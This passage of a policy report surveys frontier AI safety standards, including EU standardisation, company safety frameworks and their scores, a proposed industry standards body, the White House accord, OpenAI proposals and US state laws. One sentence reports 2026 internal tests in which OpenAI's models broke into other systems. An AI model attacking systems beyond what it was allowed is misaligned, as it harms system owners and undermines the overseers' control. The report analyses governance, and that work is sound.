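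Bias is an imperfect stand-in for the dangers that most concerned Anderljung and colleagues, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present their case as representative. Members of a standards committee would all agree that helping a terrorist make a pathogen is unacceptable in any country. They lack agreement mostly on measurement, including which tests show that a model gives real help and how much help is too much, though the latter is also partly a value judgement. Ziosi was also a vice-chair of the Code of Practice, and so had helped to build a faster alternative to the bodies that she and Roberts were assessing.

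EN 18286 is better evidence against the procedure than anything about language models, because it covers quality management, an old subject on which ISO published its first general standards in 1987. The committee did not have to wait for a scientific discovery, yet it still needed more than three years. The Commission was responsible for part of that time because it issued the request while the Act was still changing, but the rest is hard to blame on the novelty of AI.

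For frontier models, the lack of agreement probably matters more than slow voting. Even a committee that could vote instantly would not know what test result makes a model too dangerous to release. The Code took only nine months to write, partly because it does not try to settle this question. It tells developers to set their own risk levels and to use the best available methods.

### What the faster methods give up

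Roberts and Ziosi would give the formal bodies less to do. ISO and its counterparts would write process and management standards for "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand. AI safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks, would write the detailed test specifications and revise them as models change. Roberts and Ziosi reject the internet engineers' approach of dropping the formal bodies altogether, because safety standards, unlike internet protocols, need the outside pressure that Cihon described.

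A process standard lasts longer because it leaves out numerical limits, but leaving them out also weakens it. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for the risk they will accept, but its scope states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Future of Life Institute contrasts AI with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in a type of food and a laboratory can check it. Without such a limit, the draft has the same weakness as NIST's framework, because providers can comply and still reach opposite decisions.

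The division of labour also depends on the partners. Roberts and Ziosi found that MLCommons had a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but that ties with the government safety institutes looked weak. In 2026 the American institute's successor stopped publishing its reports. Industry groups are quicker, but they work closely with the companies whose models they would test. Companies also influence the formal standards bodies. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

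Codes of practice are faster to write because only a few people draft them. The chairs of the European Code had to consult, but they did not need the votes of national bodies, and the AI Office can start a revision without a new standardisation request. But companies lose the legal certainty of a presumption of conformity, and the public loses the formal safeguards of a consensus process. Companies can also decline to sign. A short text written quickly may need a lot of explanation later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, is a report on a single commitment. It interprets how developers should divide responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and adds a detailed checklist.

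*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the 2023 proposal, recommends a third approach. Lawmakers would begin with binding principles, for instance that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and regulators and outside parties would closely watch how developers meet them. As knowledge improved, lawmakers would add specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. A few requirements could be specific from the start. This addresses the 2023 warning about premature rules while still placing legal duties on developers in the meantime.

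Principles are harder to enforce than rules, and they leave companies less sure of what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accept both drawbacks as justified under certain assumptions. These include that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but lack incentives that match the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, which is a problem for a scheme that depends on close oversight, so they call for building up regulators' capacity urgently. If that does not happen, developers will in practice decide what the principles require.

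The EU has a similar arrangement for frontier models, in which the Act sets general duties and a Code explains them. The EU's capacity to supervise these models is uncertain. In the Omnibus, lawmakers told the Commission to give the AI Office enough money, equipment and permanent expert staff.

The later move to detailed rules is even less certain. The Commission can no longer give codes general validity, so the Act leaves it two main ways to obtain detailed texts that carry a presumption of conformity. It can request a harmonised standard or, if that fails, write common specifications. In October 2026 it proposed reforms to speed up European standardisation and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). If frontier model standards took as long as EN 18286, a request issued at the end of 2026 would lead to a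 first citation in spring 2030.

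## 2025 to 2026: company standards, state laws and the routes to binding rules

Frontier developers have written their own safety policies without waiting for the formal standards bodies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks. By late 2025 twelve had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company writes its own framework and mostly checks its own compliance. Breaking a framework carries no penalty unless a law imposes one, as laws in three American states now do or soon will.

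### How the frameworks compare with other industries

SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared the twelve frameworks with a benchmark adapted from risk management in nuclear power, aviation and finance (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Under this approach, a company first sets the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable test of its safeguards. The sign might be how much a model improves a novice's work on a pathogen, and the test might be how often red teams get past the filters. Once the sign exceeds a set level, the safeguards must pass their test, and if they fail, the developer pauses until they work.

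The researchers turned this approach into 65 weighted criteria in four groups and scored all twelve companies on each. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%.

| Group of criteria | What it covers | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
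| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a limit on risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance. Other industries worked out long ago how to organise audits and who may veto a decision, so most developers could improve here without new science. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices reach only 39%, probably because some of the methods do not exist yet.

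Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks outside familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Companies typically address loss of control by describing research they hope to do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer's in detail.

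The wording also gives companies a lot of discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measure their risk against what competitors are doing, so one company's lower standards could lead others to lower theirs. Some companies have weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

The exact percentages call for some caution because SaferAI both designed and applied the benchmark. The scores also cover only companies' written commitments, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. The finding about vague wording is more reliable because anyone can check it against the documents.

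Formal standards and company frameworks have almost opposite strengths. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found that company frameworks contain useful features designed for frontier models, including capability thresholds, events that trigger a new evaluation and, at some companies, outside assessments. But the frameworks often do not define risk, justify their thresholds or explain what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. International standards supply that reasoning and include checks on whether the whole risk management system is adequate, but they are abstract, and committees update them too slowly for frontier AI.

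The Oxford comparison recommends that future standards for frontier AI combine the two. Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent of each other.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that could write and apply such a standard. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. The brokers fund FINRA, but its power comes from law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

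The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how Hassabis's version would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. This would be close to the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues had treated as a fallback option, with an industry-funded body doing the testing.

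Hassabis wrote that the money would ["likely mostly come from industry"](), because the body would need world-class staff and large amounts of computing power.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) published his explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose three authors include a former chief AI adviser at NIST, compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. It recommends separating the work of defining "safe" from testing. Funding for the definitions would come only from outside the industry, while AI companies could fund shared testing tools. The article also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

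The White House considered such a plan, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been in talks, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and they decided to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. As of the last report, in late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and were still considering candidates for chief executive.

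They had not set out its enforcement powers. FINRA is effective because a law backs it. Without such a law, a developer could refuse to join the authority, and one that broke the rules might lose only its membership.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

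1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

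These commitments address the governance gap that SaferAI found. They help less with risk analysis, because an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Auditing controls is also different from testing the models directly, which Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now it creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

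### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, also called for compatible national and international standards under American leadership. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that government safety institutes around the world would help set these standards through the US testing centre, now called CAISSI. Countries would also share a way of classifying incidents in testing and in real use. These proposals would give governments a larger role than the planned Standards Authority would, although OpenAI has also promised to build a voluntary industry effort "with or without government support".

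A week later OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The 2023 proposal had treated a compulsory risk assessment before training as a possible later step. The 2026 break-ins, in which OpenAI's models attacked other systems during internal tests, strengthened the argument for requiring one.

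On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the threshold or how to pass the check. OpenAI says it wants common rules because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Cihon made much the same argument in 2019, using pollution as an example.

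OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. Roberts and Ziosi had recommended a similar division of labour.

### The "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere has an interest here too, since its framework scored lowest in SaferAI's assessment and a demanding standard might cost it more to meet than it would cost its rivals. But the concern is reasonable, and Bryson raised the same worry about regulatory capture in 2023.

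Mueller and Yoo make the strongest case for private standards in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025). They accept that industry can capture standards and that nobody has to follow them. But they argue that government regulation has faults too, and that it makes little sense to reject standards for falling short of an ideal no institution can meet. They say private standards draw on technical experts, can cross borders easily and let rival approaches compete, and they expect such standards to adapt faster than regulation. Europe's experience gives some reason to doubt that, since EN 18286 took more than three years, about as long as the AI Act took to go from proposal to law.

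Their case also depends on an open process involving many parties, which they distinguish from a consortium made up mostly of companies. The case would support the planned Standards Authority only if smaller developers, academics and consumer groups gained a real say in the Authority's decisions. Gomez's objection would then be much weaker.

### Britain's voluntary route

Britain has tried to build expertise before making rules. Its AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, tracks existing standards, carries out research and trains people to take part in standards work, but does not write standards itself. The training could help newcomers, who need a long time to become comfortable with the process, according to Roberts and Ziosi.

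The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, took on a more direct role in October 2026. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal standards. It explained that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. The institute is not seeking to mandate requirements, so it will not penalise a developer that ignores the resulting practices.

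Of the routes in 2026, this is the closest to the early stages of the 2023 proposal. It also has an international counterpart. In July, a network of government institutes from Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere completed its first best-practice guidance on evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

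The weakness of the British route is that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt its testing.

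Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help define requirements for private assurance firms, particularly those that assess AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met the requirements. This would give Britain more independent assessors, but it would not give those assessors a right to examine a model.

### State laws

California was the first American state to put safety frameworks into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for their frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

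The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The law does not name a standard that developers have to meet, and following one brings no presumption of conformity like the EU's. Developers also do not have to hire outside evaluators, but they must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model.

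The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The vague wording they found therefore has legal consequences, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise that it "may consider" pausing than a promise to pause at a specific test result. This could encourage companies to promise less. As a safeguard, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

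Advocates disagree about how well California can check compliance with SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic means of verification and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues come close to this view when they say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

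The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that the law's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss riskier models as training becomes more efficient. It cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models fell below the threshold even though the US testing centre had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must report each year on whether the law's definitions need updating, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

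New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois goes further on outside checks with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. Without an agreed frontier standard, auditors may have to judge each company largely by its own framework, and a clean audit of a weak framework would reassure the public more than it should. Auditors could instead use criteria from Appia or the planned Standards Authority,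 which would give documents written by industry a practical role in enforcing the law.

In all three states, lawmakers have made company practice a legal duty without a standards body reviewing it first. Anderljung and colleagues had expected a committee to examine and improve the practices before lawmakers relied on them.

### NIST's possible role in federal law

Bills in Congress differ on who should do that work. The VET AI Act, which Senator John Hickenlooper first introduced in 2024, would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines that developers and independent assessors could use to check AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that released an advanced system without complying would face a fine of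 at least $1 million a day.

The two approaches could work together. NIST's guidelines would give auditors in Illinois a public standard that the companies they audit did not write. Congress could decide separately whether to require testing nationwide.
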